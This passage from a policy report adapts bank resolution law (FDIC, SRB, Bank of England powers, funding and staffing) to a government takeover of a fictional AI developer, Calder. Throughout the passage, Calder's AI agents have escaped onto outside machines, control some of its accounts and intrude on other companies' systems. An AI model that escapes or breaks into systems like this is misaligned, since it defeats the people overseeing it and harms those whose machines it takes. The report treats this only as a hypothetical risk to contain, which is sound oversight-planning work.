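All three authorities can transfer assets without the consent of shareholders, creditors or customers. When the FDIC transfers assets to an existing bank, that bank's regulator must approve. If the FDIC creates a bridge bank instead, it appoints a board of five to ten people and does not have to provide any capital. The bridge bank is not a federal agency. It normally has two years to find a buyer, with up to three one-year extensions.

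In the United States, suppliers generally need the receiver's consent to end a contract during the first 90 days, or a conservator's consent during the first 45. For certain financial contracts, this restriction ends after the next business day. EU and British authorities can suspend termination rights only until the end of the next business day, but suppliers there cannot end a contract merely because of the resolution as long as the bank keeps paying and performing its side.

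Officials who must act over a weekend also need protection from personal liability. In the United States a claimant generally sues the government instead of the individual. The SRB must pay for damage it causes unlawfully, but its staff are immune for their official acts. The Bank of England and its staff are protected from damages claims unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights law.

### Acting directly or through national authorities

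The FDIC and the Bank of England use their powers themselves. The SRB can demand information and inspect banks directly, but it relies on national authorities for most of the work after a takeover, as it did with Banco Popular. Article 29 of the Regulation lets the SRB give orders straight to a bank if a national authority fails to carry out a scheme.

This arrangement makes sense for banks, because property, employment and company law differ from country to country and each national authority knows its own country's law. It suits an AI developer less well, because every extra body that handles an encryption key is another place from which someone could steal it, and few national authorities are likely to have staff who could secure a frontier model. An EU authority for AI should be able to take control of keys and computers directly and leave share transfers and employment contracts to national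 officials.

### Powers that carry over to an AI developer

The authority could replace Calder's board the same way it would replace a bank's. The American wording would also cover some unusual forms of ownership. Anthropic, for example, has a trust that elects directors through a special class of shares. A receiver would take over the trust's powers because the trust is a shareholder.

The power to order changes in advance also carries over, and it may be the most valuable. A year before the incident, an authority with the SRB's powers could have ordered Calder to run its hospital and bank services on separate machines. That would have made the shutdown its managers refused much easier, and perhaps made a takeover unnecessary.

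A bridge company could work too, but the authority would divide assets by hazard instead of by financial quality, the test a bank authority uses. It could move the hospital service, its staff and an older model into the bridge company, and leave the suspect agents behind. If the hospitals depend on the same model as the agents, the bridge company might have to run that model without its tools. Under Title II, a bridge company can also inherit the failed company's legal rights and privileges without further approval. An AI version would need the same rule for data permissions and export licences, because the hospital service might otherwise be illegal after the transfer.

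Lawmakers need to change the FDIC's power over subsidiaries before copying it for AI developers. Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the FDIC can add a subsidiary to the receivership only if the subsidiary is itself failing and two other conditions are met. A developer might keep its weights in one solvent subsidiary and its computing contracts in another, so the authority must be able to take over both.

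The other power is to cancel contracts. The FDIC can repudiate any contract it finds burdensome, and the other party can claim its direct losses but not its lost profits. This power would matter a great deal for a developer with computing agreements as large as Anthropic's. The rule is fair in an insolvency, because there is not enough money to pay everyone. But if the developer is solvent and later goes back to its owners, the rule would free shareholders from bad contracts at the suppliers' expense. The power should therefore apply only when the developer cannot pay its debts.

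### Custody of weights and keys

A receiver would own Calder's weights as soon as it was appointed, but would not necessarily control them. When the FDIC takes over a bond, the register shows the new owner and the old one has nothing left to sell. But a dismissed Calder engineer could hand over the weights and keep an identical copy. If the stored weights are encrypted, the authority has to find everyone who holds the key, because the file is useless without it.

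American bank law has two powers for stopping or reversing the removal of assets. A court can freeze the assets of anyone the FDIC names, without the usual proof that the harm is immediate and irreparable. The FDIC can also recover property that the bank's insiders or debtors moved in the previous five years to obstruct the agency. Both powers work well for money, which a person no longer has once it is returned. They would work less well for model weights, because recovering one copy doesn't show that no others exist.

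An AI statute would therefore have to require everyone with a copy or a key to declare it, hand it over by a stated hour and keep nothing. This duty should bind former employees, business partners and outside testers as well as the company, with criminal penalties for anyone who secretly keeps a copy. The SRB's investigators may copy a bank's records, but an AI statute should normally require investigators to examine the weights where they are stored, because every official copy would be another that could be stolen.

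### Orders to computing suppliers

The authority would get much of what it needs from a cloud provider through the developer's own contract. As Calder's legal successor, it could log in as the customer, shut down machines and download records. The rules against termination would stop the provider from cancelling the contract.

That is not enough in a case like Calder's. Calder cannot tell which of its accounts the agents control, so the provider cannot tell which instructions are genuine. Some of the agents are also on other customers' machines, over which Calder has no contractual rights. The authority would need to give the provider binding orders of its own, for example to isolate a group of machines, lock out every existing administrator, preserve the logs and reserve enough computing power for the hospitals.

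Bank law gives authorities some power over banks' suppliers, but mostly to inspect them rather than give them orders. The SRB can question outsourcing companies, and the American Bank Service Company Act lets regulators examine companies that perform services for banks. EU and British authorities can require a failed bank's sister companies to keep providing services, but this power does not cover unrelated companies. An AI authority's orders would have force over servers abroad only if the other country recognised them, so it would have to negotiate such cooperation before a failure, as bank authorities do.

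### Halting training runs and agents

A conservator with all the directors' powers could tell Calder's staff to stop a training run, so bank law seems to cover that case. But a bank conservator has to preserve the business and its assets, and stopping a run could waste months of computing. The statute should say plainly that the authority may stop training or withdraw an agent's tools to prevent serious harm, even if the company loses money.

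If Calder's customers have built their own agents on its model, the authority can stop those agents by cutting off access, but this may breach thousands of contracts. The authority would need the right to suspend service without the usual liability, and to restore the hospitals' access first.

A receiver has no power over agents that have already broken into other companies' machines, because it inherits only Calder's rights and Calder has no right to touch those machines. The owners could consent to the agents' removal, but if they can't be found, or if hundreds of companies are involved, the authority would need a warrant. In 2021 the US Justice Department used a warrant to delete malicious code from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange servers whose owners had not removed it.

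### Running, transferring or deleting a model

The authority must eventually decide what happens to the model. When the FDIC sells a bank's assets, it must seek the highest present value, ensure adequate competition and treat bidders fairly. Applying that rule to a frontier model would be dangerous, because the highest bidder might be the company least able to keep it secure. Deleting the model would usually breach the duty to seek the highest value. Title II adds the aim of limiting harm to the financial system, but this does not cover the danger of a model that could attack a power grid.

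The EU's wording is a better starting point. Under Article 14 of the Regulation, the SRB must avoid destroying value unless doing so is necessary to achieve the resolution's aims. If preventing severe harm were one of those aims, the authority could delete a model when no safer choice remained.

Any sale should need the testing body's approval, just as a bank that buys assets from the FDIC needs its regulator's. The seller would also have to prove that it kept no copy, which will be difficult for the reasons already given. Deleting the weights is irreversible and could destroy evidence of what went wrong. The FDIC must generally keep a failed bank's records for six years. An AI authority could keep a sealed, encrypted copy of the weights for a similar period if it could protect them better than the developer had. Otherwise, it should delete the weights and keep only the logs and test results.

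### A minimum list of powers

The list below is original analysis, extrapolated from the bank statutes and the Calder case. It assumes that other provisions supply court review and compensation. It omits the Treasury's power to change other laws by order, which would be convenient for unforeseen technological problems but is too broad to use against a solvent company.

| Power | Task it serves | Nearest bank provision |
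|---|---|---|
| Inspect systems and logs, and require an up-to-date register of weight copies, key holders and critical customers | Planning a takeover | Regulation Arts 34–36 |
| Order changes in advance, such as separate machines for critical services | Making a partial shutdown possible | Regulation Art. 10; Banking Act s. 3A |
| Impose a short hold before the takeover | Containing harm while officials decide | Directive Art. 33a, which freezes payments |
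| Exercise the powers of owners, directors and managers, including at affiliates that hold weights, keys or computing contracts | Running the company | FDI Act s. 11(d)(2) |
| Take sole custody of weights and keys, and make anyone else with a copy surrender or delete it | Preventing theft and secret use | None; FDI Act s. 11(d)(18) freezes assets |
| Hold suppliers to their contracts and give computing suppliers binding orders | Isolating machines, saving logs and keeping services running | FDI Act s. 11(e)(13) for the contracts; none for the orders |
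| Stop training runs, agents and customer access, and remove agents from outside machines with consent or a warrant | Stopping the harm | None |
| Transfer services, contracts and permits to a buyer or bridge company | Keeping hospitals and other critical users supplied | FDI Act s. 11(d)(2)(G) and (n); Dodd-Frank s. 210(h) |
| Decide whether to run, transfer, seal or delete each model, putting safety before sale price | Ending the takeover safely | Regulation Art. 14, in part |
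| Protect officials, and suppliers and staff who follow orders in good faith | Letting people act quickly | Banking Act s. 244, for officials |

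## Operating budgets and resolution funds

Most of the powers on that list cost money to use, and a resolution authority needs both an operating budget and a resolution fund. The operating budget pays for the people and systems that keep the authority ready, even in years when no bank fails. The resolution fund is money the authority has saved, or may borrow, for an actual failure, for example to put capital into a bridge bank. The two differ greatly in size; the FDIC's fund is more than sixty times its yearly operating expenses.

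### The FDIC's budget and its fund

The FDIC's operating budget for 2026 is $2.49 billion, 16.4 per cent less than for 2025. *2026 FDIC Operating Budget* (Hill, 2025) attributes the cut mainly to reducing authorised staff by nearly a fifth. *Proposed 2026 FDIC Operating Budget* (Gentry, 2025), which went to the board, gives a total of $2.53 billion because it includes $47 million for the FDIC's inspector general. Congress sets that sum, and the board approves only the rest.

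The FDIC's budget has separate parts for readiness and for failures, and managers cannot move money between them. About $2.29 billion pays for ongoing operations, including bank supervision and the permanent resolution staff. Another $200 million pays for the extra work when banks fail or nearly fail, including $174 million for outside contractors. The FDIC spent only half of the equivalent sum in 2025, largely because it had less failure work than expected, according to the *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board* (Gentry, 2025).

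Two FDIC divisions specialise in resolution. In the agency's budget tables, the Division of Resolutions and Receiverships, which handles failed banks, has about $202 million, and the Division of Complex Institution Supervision and Resolution, which deals with the largest groups, has about $109 million. About $65 million of the Resolutions and Receiverships budget is for bank failures, so keeping both divisions ready costs about $246 million a year. Lawyers and computer specialists elsewhere in the agency bring the full cost of receivership work to $485 million.

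The Deposit Insurance Fund pays for all of this. Insured banks pay charges into the fund, and the FDIC invests the money in government bonds. In 2025 the fund earned $4.6 billion in interest, nearly twice the agency's operating expenses. At the end of September 2026 it held $163.5 billion, or 1.50 per cent of insured deposits, according to Shah's *FDIC-Insured Banks' Q3 Earnings Grow Y/Y, Asset Quality Holds Steady*. RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025) gives the legal minimum as 1.35 per cent and the FDIC's own target as 2 per cent. Even so, the FDIC proposed in June 2026 to cut what it charges banks, citing the fund's health, according to American Banker's *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (2026).

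The FDIC set aside $41 billion for losses in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, but the fund shrank by only $6.4 billion because the agency booked $33.2 billion in charges to banks. These included a special charge for the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at the two failed banks. Banks had paid $14.7 billion of the special charge by the end of 2025. If the fund runs short, the FDIC can borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury.

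Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the FDIC would fund a resolution by borrowing from the Treasury rather than drawing on a fund built up in advance. It has not yet done so. In the first 30 days, it could borrow up to 10 per cent of the failed group's total assets, or $50 billion for a group with $500 billion in assets. After that, the limit is 90 per cent of the fair value of the assets available to repay the loan. The FDIC would repay the Treasury from the group's own assets first. If they are not enough, it must charge creditors who received more than they would have in a liquidation, and then other large financial companies, to repay the Treasury within five years. Taxpayers may not bear any loss.

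### The SRB's two pots

Banks pay for both the running costs of the Single Resolution Board (SRB) and its fund, with no money from the general EU budget. The running costs have recently been roughly €100 million to €150 million a year. Banks cover them through yearly administrative contributions, mostly from the large banks that the SRB is directly responsible for.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) announced that the Single Resolution Fund held more than €81 billion at the end of 2025. The fund's target is at least 1 per cent of covered deposits, which are those protected by national guarantee schemes, in the banking union's 21 countries. Banks built the fund over eight years, and the SRB (2023) put their payments for 2023 at €11.3 billion. Because the fund is still at its target, banks will pay nothing into it for a third consecutive year. The SRB checks the fund against its target every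 year and can start collecting again.

The law makes the fund hard to draw on. The fund can normally absorb a bank's losses only after owners and creditors have borne losses equal to 8 per cent of the bank's liabilities, and it can then usually contribute no more than 5 per cent of those liabilities. The sale of Banco Popular used none of the fund's money. Governments also planned a public credit line in case several large banks failed together. Nordot reported in February 2024 that a treaty would add €68 billion, but Italy's parliament had voted against ratifying the treaty in December 2023.

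### The British levy after the event

The Bank of England's published levy figures don't list resolution separately. The Bank pays for this work from a levy on banks and building societies, which its *Statistical Notice 2026/03* (2026) describes as funding policy work on financial stability and monetary policy. The Bank puts the levy for 2026/27 at £700 million. About £353 million of that appears to be for the year's policy work, and £40 million makes up for collecting too little the year before. The other £307 million is a cost of moving away from an older system, in which banks left interest-free deposits at the Bank and it paid its costs from the investment income.

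Britain has no standing fund for resolutions. Large banks must issue enough shares and long-term debt for their own investors to recapitalise them, but small banks, which included Silicon Valley Bank UK, need not. If the resolution of such a bank had needed new capital, taxpayers might have had to supply it at first, according to HM Treasury's *Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Bill Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2024).

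The UK Parliament's *Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Act 2025* (2025) moves that cost to the industry. When the Bank of England sells a failing bank or transfers it to a bridge bank, it can now demand money from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, the body that repays depositors. The payment can cover new capital, the bridge bank's running costs and the authorities' own expenses. If necessary, the scheme borrows the money from commercial lenders or the government, and it recovers the payment from the industry afterwards. Each bank's share depends on its protected deposits and how risky it is, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *The PRA’s implementation of the Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Act* (2025). Credit unions are exempt. The Bank of England must return any money it does not need.

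The scheme can collect no more than £1.5 billion a year from banks. That is more than enough for a typical case, since HM Treasury estimates the median cost of recapitalising a small bank at £50 million, compared with £470 million to pay out its depositors. If the three largest small banks failed together, the cost would be about £2.5 billion, which would take at least two years of levies to collect. A government loan would cover the shortfall in the meantime. Freshfields' *New UK bank levy for resolution becomes law* (2025) notes that the Act is aimed at small banks but leaves the Bank of England some flexibility.

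### Why none of them waits for a yearly vote

Bank resolution authorities need a fund or a credit line in place before a bank fails. An authority that had to ask a legislature for money on a Saturday could not open the bank on Monday, and a public debate would tell depositors which bank was in trouble. The operating budget is less urgent, but a legislature that votes on it every year can cut it to punish an unpopular decision, and a large bank with friends in the legislature could ask for such a cut. Fairness also matters. After the rescues of 2008, few politicians wanted taxpayers to pay for bank failures, and in the European banking union 21 national parliaments would have had to agree to pay for one another's banks.

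Funding an agency with banks' money does not guarantee its independence. Banks, not taxpayers, pay the FDIC's salaries, yet much of the agency's underspending in 2025 came from vacancies, which Gentry attributes partly to a federal hiring freeze. Similarly, the inspector general's budget comes out of the Deposit Insurance Fund, but Congress decides its size. A law for AI would have to specify both who funds the resolution authority and who controls its spending.

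Avoiding a yearly vote also weakens democratic control. The British Act makes up for some of this by requiring the Bank of England to notify two parliamentary committees when it demands money and to report to the Chancellor, who must put the report before Parliament. A legislature should require at least this much reporting from a body that could seize a solvent AI company.

### What the money would buy at Calder

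A bank's resolution fund mostly makes loans or covers the gap between what the bank's assets are worth and what it owes, and much of the money comes back. In the 2008 crisis, the British compensation scheme paid out £20.9 billion and recovered £20 billion from the failed banks, so the £3.5 billion in interest on its borrowing cost the industry more than the unrecovered payments did. At an AI developer, the fund would pay for electricity, rented computers and wages, and it could not recover money by reselling computing time that had already been used.

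Suppose Calder, the solvent developer whose agents escaped, earns $3.5 billion a month. After the takeover, the authority stops the agents and cuts off most customers but keeps the hospital and bank services running. The figures are invented and assume Calder must keep paying for all the computers it has rented.

| Monthly, in billions of dollars | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
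| Revenue | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Computing | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wages and other costs | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Balance | +0.7 | −1.3 |

A company with record revenue now loses $1.3 billion a month. If it had $2 billion in cash, that would last about six weeks, and a six-month takeover would need another $5.8 billion. Real commitments could be far larger. Anthropic alone may have committed an estimated $517 billion to computing, though those contracts run for years. The Deposit Insurance Fund, which insures deposits at more than 4,000 banks, holds less than a third of that amount.

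A fund should not try to cover commitments on that scale. The law could instead let the authority postpone payment for computers it has switched off. If half of Calder's computers were idle, the monthly loss would fall from $1.3 billion to $50 million. The suppliers would in effect be lending Calder $1.25 billion a month, so the law would need to limit the delay, and the authority would need enough money to pay any supplier that could not survive it.

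Title II's credit line would also need a different limit. If Calder's accounts showed $40 billion in assets, the FDIC's rule would let the authority borrow $4 billion in the first month, which is ample. After 30 days, however, the limit depends on the value of assets that can repay the loan. If engineers concluded that the model was too dangerous to sell or run, Calder's most valuable asset would be worth almost nothing to a lender, and the authority could borrow less just as its work became harder. An AI law should tie the limit to the cost of keeping essential services running and the weights secure for a fixed period, such as six months.

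### A levy without depositors

Banks benefit from the deposit insurance they pay for. It makes customers willing to leave savings with them, and paying for another bank's failure also protects them from runs. AI developers have no insured depositors. A hospital that loses its software when a developer fails has no guaranteed claim on anyone, and a developer might even gain customers when a rival closes.

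A levy would therefore have to rest on the risk that developers create for other people. There is a precedent in American nuclear law. If an accident at one reactor causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, every reactor operator owes a share of the excess, in instalments with a yearly cap. They pay because they run the same kind of hazardous plant, whether or not they benefit from the payment.

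The small number of payers is a bigger difficulty, since perhaps half a dozen companies would owe most of an AI levy. If one of them paid 40 per cent of the authority's operating budget, the authority would lose that money by closing the company. A payer that large could also threaten to move abroad, or delay payment by challenging its bill in court. And if investors lost confidence in AI generally, all the payers might run short of cash in the same month, when the authority was most likely to need their money. Banks can also get into trouble together, but there are thousands of them, and many are not in the same business as the one that failed.

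Lawmakers could widen the group by including the largest computing suppliers, which earn a great deal from frontier AI and would carry out many of the authority's orders. They would also need to replace protected deposits as the basis for each share. Revenue is easy to audit, but using it would miss a developer that keeps a dangerous model for internal use. Using spending on computing would include such a developer. Mehta's risk measures would be fairer in principle, but they are too new to use for setting shares.

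### Levy or general taxation

The argument for a levy is that those who profit from the risk should pay for containing it. If taxpayers financed takeovers, investors could expect public money to keep a failing developer in business, a rescue that Casar and Waters want to rule out. Fixing the levy's rate in law for several years also protects the authority from a hostile budget vote. The American and British governments' model-testing units lack this protection because they depend on public money.

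The argument for taxation is that containing escaped agents protects everyone, as a fire service does, and countries generally fund such services through taxes. Tax funding doesn't disappear when one company closes. It also gives developers less influence over the authority and less reason to think they have paid for a right to be rescued. A legislature that approves the money can ask why a private company is still in government hands.

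A levy on developers should fund most of the authority's operating budget, and a Treasury credit line should fund any takeover. The law should fix the levy's formula for about five years and cap any one company's share at, say, a fifth, with taxes covering the remainder and the cost of setting up the authority. That would keep the budget stable if a company paying the levy fails. A takeover should be funded by credit because six months of computing and wages is too much for a handful of companies to save up in advance, and a large idle fund would be hard to justify for an event that may never happen. The credit line would also be available on the first day.

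The company should repay that loan before its owners receive anything. Calder could realistically do this if its ordinary business resumes, because a surplus of $700 million a month would repay $5.8 billion in less than nine months. If the company can't repay, the other developers should cover the loss through a levy with a yearly cap, as British banks would. The cap should be low enough that one developer's failure doesn't cause another's, even if the Treasury then has to wait ten years for its money instead of five.

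## Staffing and readiness at the three bank authorities

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC had more than $120 billion in its insurance fund but too few people trained for a failure of that size. An authority for AI developers could also lack trained staff, even with a generous credit line, because assembling a team of specialists takes longer than arranging a loan.

### Headcounts

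The FDIC's Division of Complex Institution Supervision and Resolution (the "large-bank division" below) monitors banks with at least $100 billion in assets and prepares to resolve them. The Division of Resolutions and Receiverships (the "receiverships division") handles smaller banks and sells the assets that remain after any failure. The figure for the whole agency comes from the *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) by the FDIC's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

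| Body | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FDIC, whole agency | About 5,140 | Inspector General, spring 2026 |
| FDIC large-bank division | About 230 | Estimate: 285 at the end of 2023, less the fifth that left in 2025 |
| FDIC receiverships division | About 300 | Estimate: its budget for ongoing work is a quarter larger than the large-bank division's |
| SRB | 400 to 500 | Approximate range in recent years |
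| Bank of England, Resolution Directorate | Perhaps 100 to 200 | Rough estimate |

Only part of the large-bank division works on resolution. In February 2023, 28 of the 97 positions in the branch that plans and leads takeovers were vacant. The SRB can also draw on national authorities, whose staff sit on its planning teams. The Bank of England can draw on its own lawyers and supervisors.

### A year without large failures

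In a quiet year, the large-bank division mostly reads banks' resolution plans and writes its own. The first review of a bank's plan takes about four months. Staff then write an internal assessment that sets out the options for resolving the bank and rates how hard that would be. They also maintain step-by-step guides to 14 areas of work, from valuation to creditors' claims.

Some of the work is checking data. Most large regional banks must have systems that can calculate how much of each account is insured. Under a 2024 rule, the FDIC also tests whether a bank could quickly fill a "virtual data room", an online collection of documents for possible buyers. It expects banks' plans to name those buyers so that it knows whom to contact if it has to sell a bank over a weekend.

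The receiverships division also handles real cases. At the end of 2025 it was still managing 44 receiverships with $24.3 billion in assets, and small banks continue to fail. Pulaski Savings Bank in Chicago, which had one branch and $46 million in assets, failed in January 2025.

### The failures of spring 2023

Three of the four largest bank failures in American history happened within eight weeks in 2023. The FDIC's guidance had assumed a slower decline, with about 180 days of heightened monitoring followed by 90 days of final preparation. The table draws on FDIC OIG's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024).

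| | Silicon Valley Bank | Signature Bank | First Republic Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $209 billion | $110 billion | $229 billion |
| Date of failure | 10 March | 12 March | 1 May |
| Heightened monitoring | None | None | 48 days |
| Final preparation | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days |
| Bank's own resolution plan | First version, still under review | None due until June 2023 | Third version, still under review |
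| Outcome | Bridge bank, then sale to First Citizens | Bridge bank, then sale to Flagstar | Immediate sale to JPMorgan Chase |

Silicon Valley Bank had been on the FDIC's watch list for 323 days, but the heightened monitoring stage, when the two divisions were supposed to agree on who would do what, never took place. In November 2022 a senior official had told an advisory committee that a large regional bank would probably fail quickly, by running out of cash, but the written procedures made no allowance for such a failure.

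That same month the large-bank division held an exercise on Signature. Staff discussed three questions and concluded that the FDIC would probably have to liquidate the bank. Four months later the FDIC ran it as a bridge bank instead. The FDIC had received Silicon Valley Bank's resolution plan in December, but the receiverships division first saw it on 9 March, the day before the bank failed. The plan named no possible buyers.

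The FDIC had not settled how many people a failure of this size would need. Draft estimates from 2022 showed a shortage of 66 people, including 26 in external communications, 23 in keeping a bank's operations running and 10 in managing the resolution itself. Staff worked through nights and weekends, and in April the receiverships division asked for 50 more positions. Its role overlapped with that of the large-bank division, so both sometimes asked a failed bank's employees for the same data. Some staff did not know who the executive lead was, or what that person could decide. The large-bank division had expected contractors to sit on the bridge banks' boards, but there was no time to hire them, so FDIC officials filled the seats. Some of those officials said afterwards that they had needed training, although the agency had offered an online course for the role since 2018.

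By May 2022, specialists from both divisions had also identified 15 significant technology gaps. One was that the FDIC's methods for securing a failed bank's computers would not work at the scale of a large bank. The agency had not closed the gaps when the banks failed, and it managed partly by using the banks' own systems and staff.

The FDIC therefore had to persuade those employees to stay. It quickly arranged retention packages for thousands of people at the bridge banks. Press reports at the time said it had offered Silicon Valley Bank's staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their normal pay. The FDIC also hired a chief executive for each bridge bank through a search programme it had set up beforehand. Officials considered both efforts successful. The FDIC sold Signature eight days after it failed and Silicon Valley Bank after 16.

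The government's guarantee of all deposits at these two banks made the job easier, because the FDIC could move every account to a bridge bank without working out which ones were insured. The authority's job at Calder would be harder in one respect, because it could not safely rely on the company's own systems when the agents might control some of them.

### The Inspector General's evaluation

FDIC OIG worked on the evaluation (EVAL-25-02) from March to October 2024 and published it that December. Its staff interviewed officials from both divisions and read the divisions' procedures, plans and reviews of the 2023 failures. They compared their findings with the FDIC's own framework for crisis readiness, which calls for regular planning, training, exercises and evaluation, and concluded that the FDIC's readiness was "not sufficiently mature" to make its crisis response consistently efficient.

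The evaluation has five findings, on resources, procedures, plans for individual banks, training and exercises, and monitoring. The Inspector General treats the resources finding, which covers a lack of staff and technology and poor coordination between divisions, as an underlying cause of the other four. The large-bank division had been below its authorised size of 369 people at the end of 2023 by 84, and had been below its authorised size every year since its creation in 2019. It had aimed to halve its vacancies in 2023 but failed because too many people left. When the three banks collapsed, the division's procedures were drafts only six months old, with 35 high-priority gaps. Staff in the receiverships division hardly knew these procedures, so they used the ones they had for smaller banks.

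Resolution plans were late partly because the FDIC, to spare banks paperwork, stopped requiring them in November 2018 while it reconsidered its rule. In 2021 it resumed the requirement only for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Without the pause, Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic would probably have filed plans in 2019, and Signature in 2021.

The FDIC accepted all 11 recommendations and promised to complete them by June 2026. The last column of the table is based on the FDIC OIG's *Unimplemented Recommendations*, which lists those still open on 1 November 2026.

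| Recommendation | FDIC's target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Set up an agency-wide committee to track staff and technology needs | March 2025 | Open |
| Fill the gaps in the large-bank procedures | March 2025 | Closed |
| Involve other divisions in writing those procedures | December 2025 | Closed |
| Convert all internal bank assessments to a new format | March 2025 | Closed |
| Review resolution plans jointly | March 2025 | Closed |
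| Train key staff for their roles in a resolution | June 2026 | Open |
| Hold regular exercises across divisions | June 2026 | Closed |
| Agree in writing which division does what | December 2024 | Closed |
| Rank and track the lessons of 2023 | December 2025 | Closed |
| Carry out regular internal reviews | September 2025 | Closed |
| Assess overall readiness | March 2025 | Closed |

A recommendation may remain open after the FDIC has carried it out if the Inspector General has not yet verified the work. An undated list on the web page for FDIC OIG's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* also includes the recommendation on exercises.

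FDIC management replied that its existing framework had enabled it to act swiftly in 2023, and the speed of the three sales supports that. The Inspector General judged the agency mainly by how well it followed its own framework, and did not estimate how much the weaknesses cost. Even so, the delay over the resource committee is hard to excuse, because the committee's deadline passed in March 2025, just as the agency was starting to lose large numbers of staff.

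### The cuts of 2025 and Hill's reforms

The FDIC shrank from over 6,300 employees to just over 5,000 during 2025. FDIC OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026) lists 593 employees who accepted the government's deferred resignation offer, 289 who took early retirement or a payment to leave, and 481 who left in other ways, largely through ordinary turnover.

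The receiverships division lost 22 per cent of its staff, and 28 per cent of those who remain could retire in 2026. The large-bank division lost more than 20 per cent, with significant losses in the branch that leads takeovers. The computing, contracting and legal teams that support a resolution also shrank.

The FDIC OIG warns that losses like these can affect the FDIC's institutional knowledge, readiness for resolutions and ability to respond to a crisis, though it says the full effect is still unknown. Contractors may not be able to make up for the lost staff. In June 2025 the OIG found that the FDIC had too few financial advisers under contract, no prices agreed in advance and no emergency purchasing team.

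Travis Hill, whom the Senate confirmed as the FDIC's chairman in December 2025, says the cuts have not harmed the agency's core work. That is plausible for ordinary supervision, because the number of banks is falling and most are healthy. The FDIC also says it will have enough examiners to carry out every examination the law requires. But only a large failure or a demanding exercise would show whether it could handle another series of bank failures like the one in spring 2023.

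Hill is also changing how the FDIC prepares for failures. He said in a statement that he wanted to better prepare the agency for a large failure, apply the lessons of past ones and drop requirements whose benefits do not justify the burden. He has begun with resolution plans, which the FDIC has proposed requiring from fewer banks. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026), the agency also planned to waive some valuation material in the 2026 plans because that material had not proved valuable in reviewing the 2025 plans.

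The events of 2023 partly support him. Staff said they had lacked practical knowledge of the banks' employees, technology and operations, which long valuation exercises would not have given them. But the FDIC's 2018 pause also began as an effort to improve the planning rule, and it left the agency without a plan for Signature. Shorter plans will improve readiness if staff use the time saved to run exercises. In divisions that have just lost a fifth of their people, staff may instead spend that time covering vacant jobs.

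FDIC OIG's list of open recommendations includes one for the agency to develop procedures for valuing unusual assets at large regional banks. An authority that had to value model weights would have a much harder task.

### How the SRB and the Bank of England test themselves

The SRB rehearses through "dry runs", in which its staff work through an imaginary bank failure with national authorities and other EU institutions. Since 2024 its strategy has shifted from writing plans towards testing them, so banks increasingly have to show that they could, for example, produce valuation data on time. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU bodies, reported in 2017 that the SRB had too few staff and that its plans were incomplete. In January 2021 the Court found that the plans had improved but still lacked some required elements, including a clear account of the obstacles to resolving each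 bank.

The Bank of England requires the largest British banks to assess their own readiness and then publishes its opinion of each one. In June 2022 it found shortcomings at three of the eight. Publication gives those banks a strong reason to improve, but the public learns little from it about whether the Bank of England's own staff are ready. The Bank tests its staff with simulations, some of them run with American and European authorities. The International Monetary Fund reviewed Britain's arrangements in 2022 and was broadly favourable.

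Favourable reviews deserve some caution, as the confidence in Credit Suisse's emergency plans showed. The sale of Silicon Valley Bank UK is better evidence of what the Bank of England can do in a weekend, but the bank was small and HSBC wanted to buy it. Of the three authorities, only the FDIC has recently dealt with several large failures at once, which is one reason its weaknesses are well documented.

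### Keeping a rarely used skill alive

The FDIC's experience with Title II, which it has never used, is the closest match to what a body that might act once a decade would face. In September 2023, its Inspector General found that over more than 12 years the FDIC had not kept a consistent focus on the programme or fully established what it needed to carry out a takeover. One of the review's 17 recommendations, to complete a full set of procedures, was still open in November 2026.

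Such lapses are easy to understand, because preparation for an unlikely event has no deadline and other work does. In 2023 the bank failures also delayed preparation by taking staff away from updating the assessments of other banks. The authorities also lose experience as people leave. If a tenth of the staff left every year, 35 of every 100 people who worked on one takeover would still be there ten years later, and at the rate the receiverships division lost people in 2025, eight would.

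Small bank failures help keep the receiverships division in practice. Failures like Pulaski's gave its staff experience in closing a bank, paying depositors and selling assets, and they relied on those routines in 2023. The large-bank division has no such regular practice. The 2019 proposal to create it described the resolution of large, complex institutions as "different, new" and untested. An AI authority would also lack regular practice, because there are only a few frontier developers and it could not count on a small one failing each year.

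The authority's staff would therefore need everyday work that uses the same skills as a takeover. They could use the powers described earlier to inspect each developer's register of weight copies, check that hospital services run on separate machines, and investigate incidents too small to justify a takeover. This work would also teach them how each company's systems are laid out, which the receiverships division had little chance to learn about Silicon Valley Bank.

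They would also need exercises that go beyond discussing three questions. Once a year at each developer, the authority could isolate a group of test machines, replace the administrators' access and restore a copy of a critical service elsewhere, while outside observers time each step. This would use some of the developer's computing time and might annoy its managers, but the authority would learn before an emergency whether its instructions worked and who was missing.

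For each role in a takeover, the authority should name a person and a deputy who have practised it and can start within hours. The FDIC had a day's notice even with Silicon Valley Bank, but the fastest procedure for Calder would put the authority in charge nine hours after engineers discovered the incident. The law should also set a minimum number of trained staff and require the authority to tell the legislature when it has fewer.

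## Independence and limits on the authority's power

Trained staff are of little use if the people in charge are reluctant to send them in. A supervisor that declares a bank failing also admits that its own supervision did not prevent the failure, so it may give the bank another few months to recover while the losses grow. In the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board supervised savings institutions, promoted them and controlled the fund that insured their deposits. It let hundreds of insolvent institutions stay open, partly because these jobs conflicted and partly because the insurance fund lacked the money to close so many. Congress abolished the Board in 1989, and the crisis eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

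### Separating the supervisor from the receiver

One FDIC division examines banks and two others handle takeovers, but all three answer to the same chairman. The main supervisor of many banks is a different agency, as the Federal Reserve was for Silicon Valley Bank.

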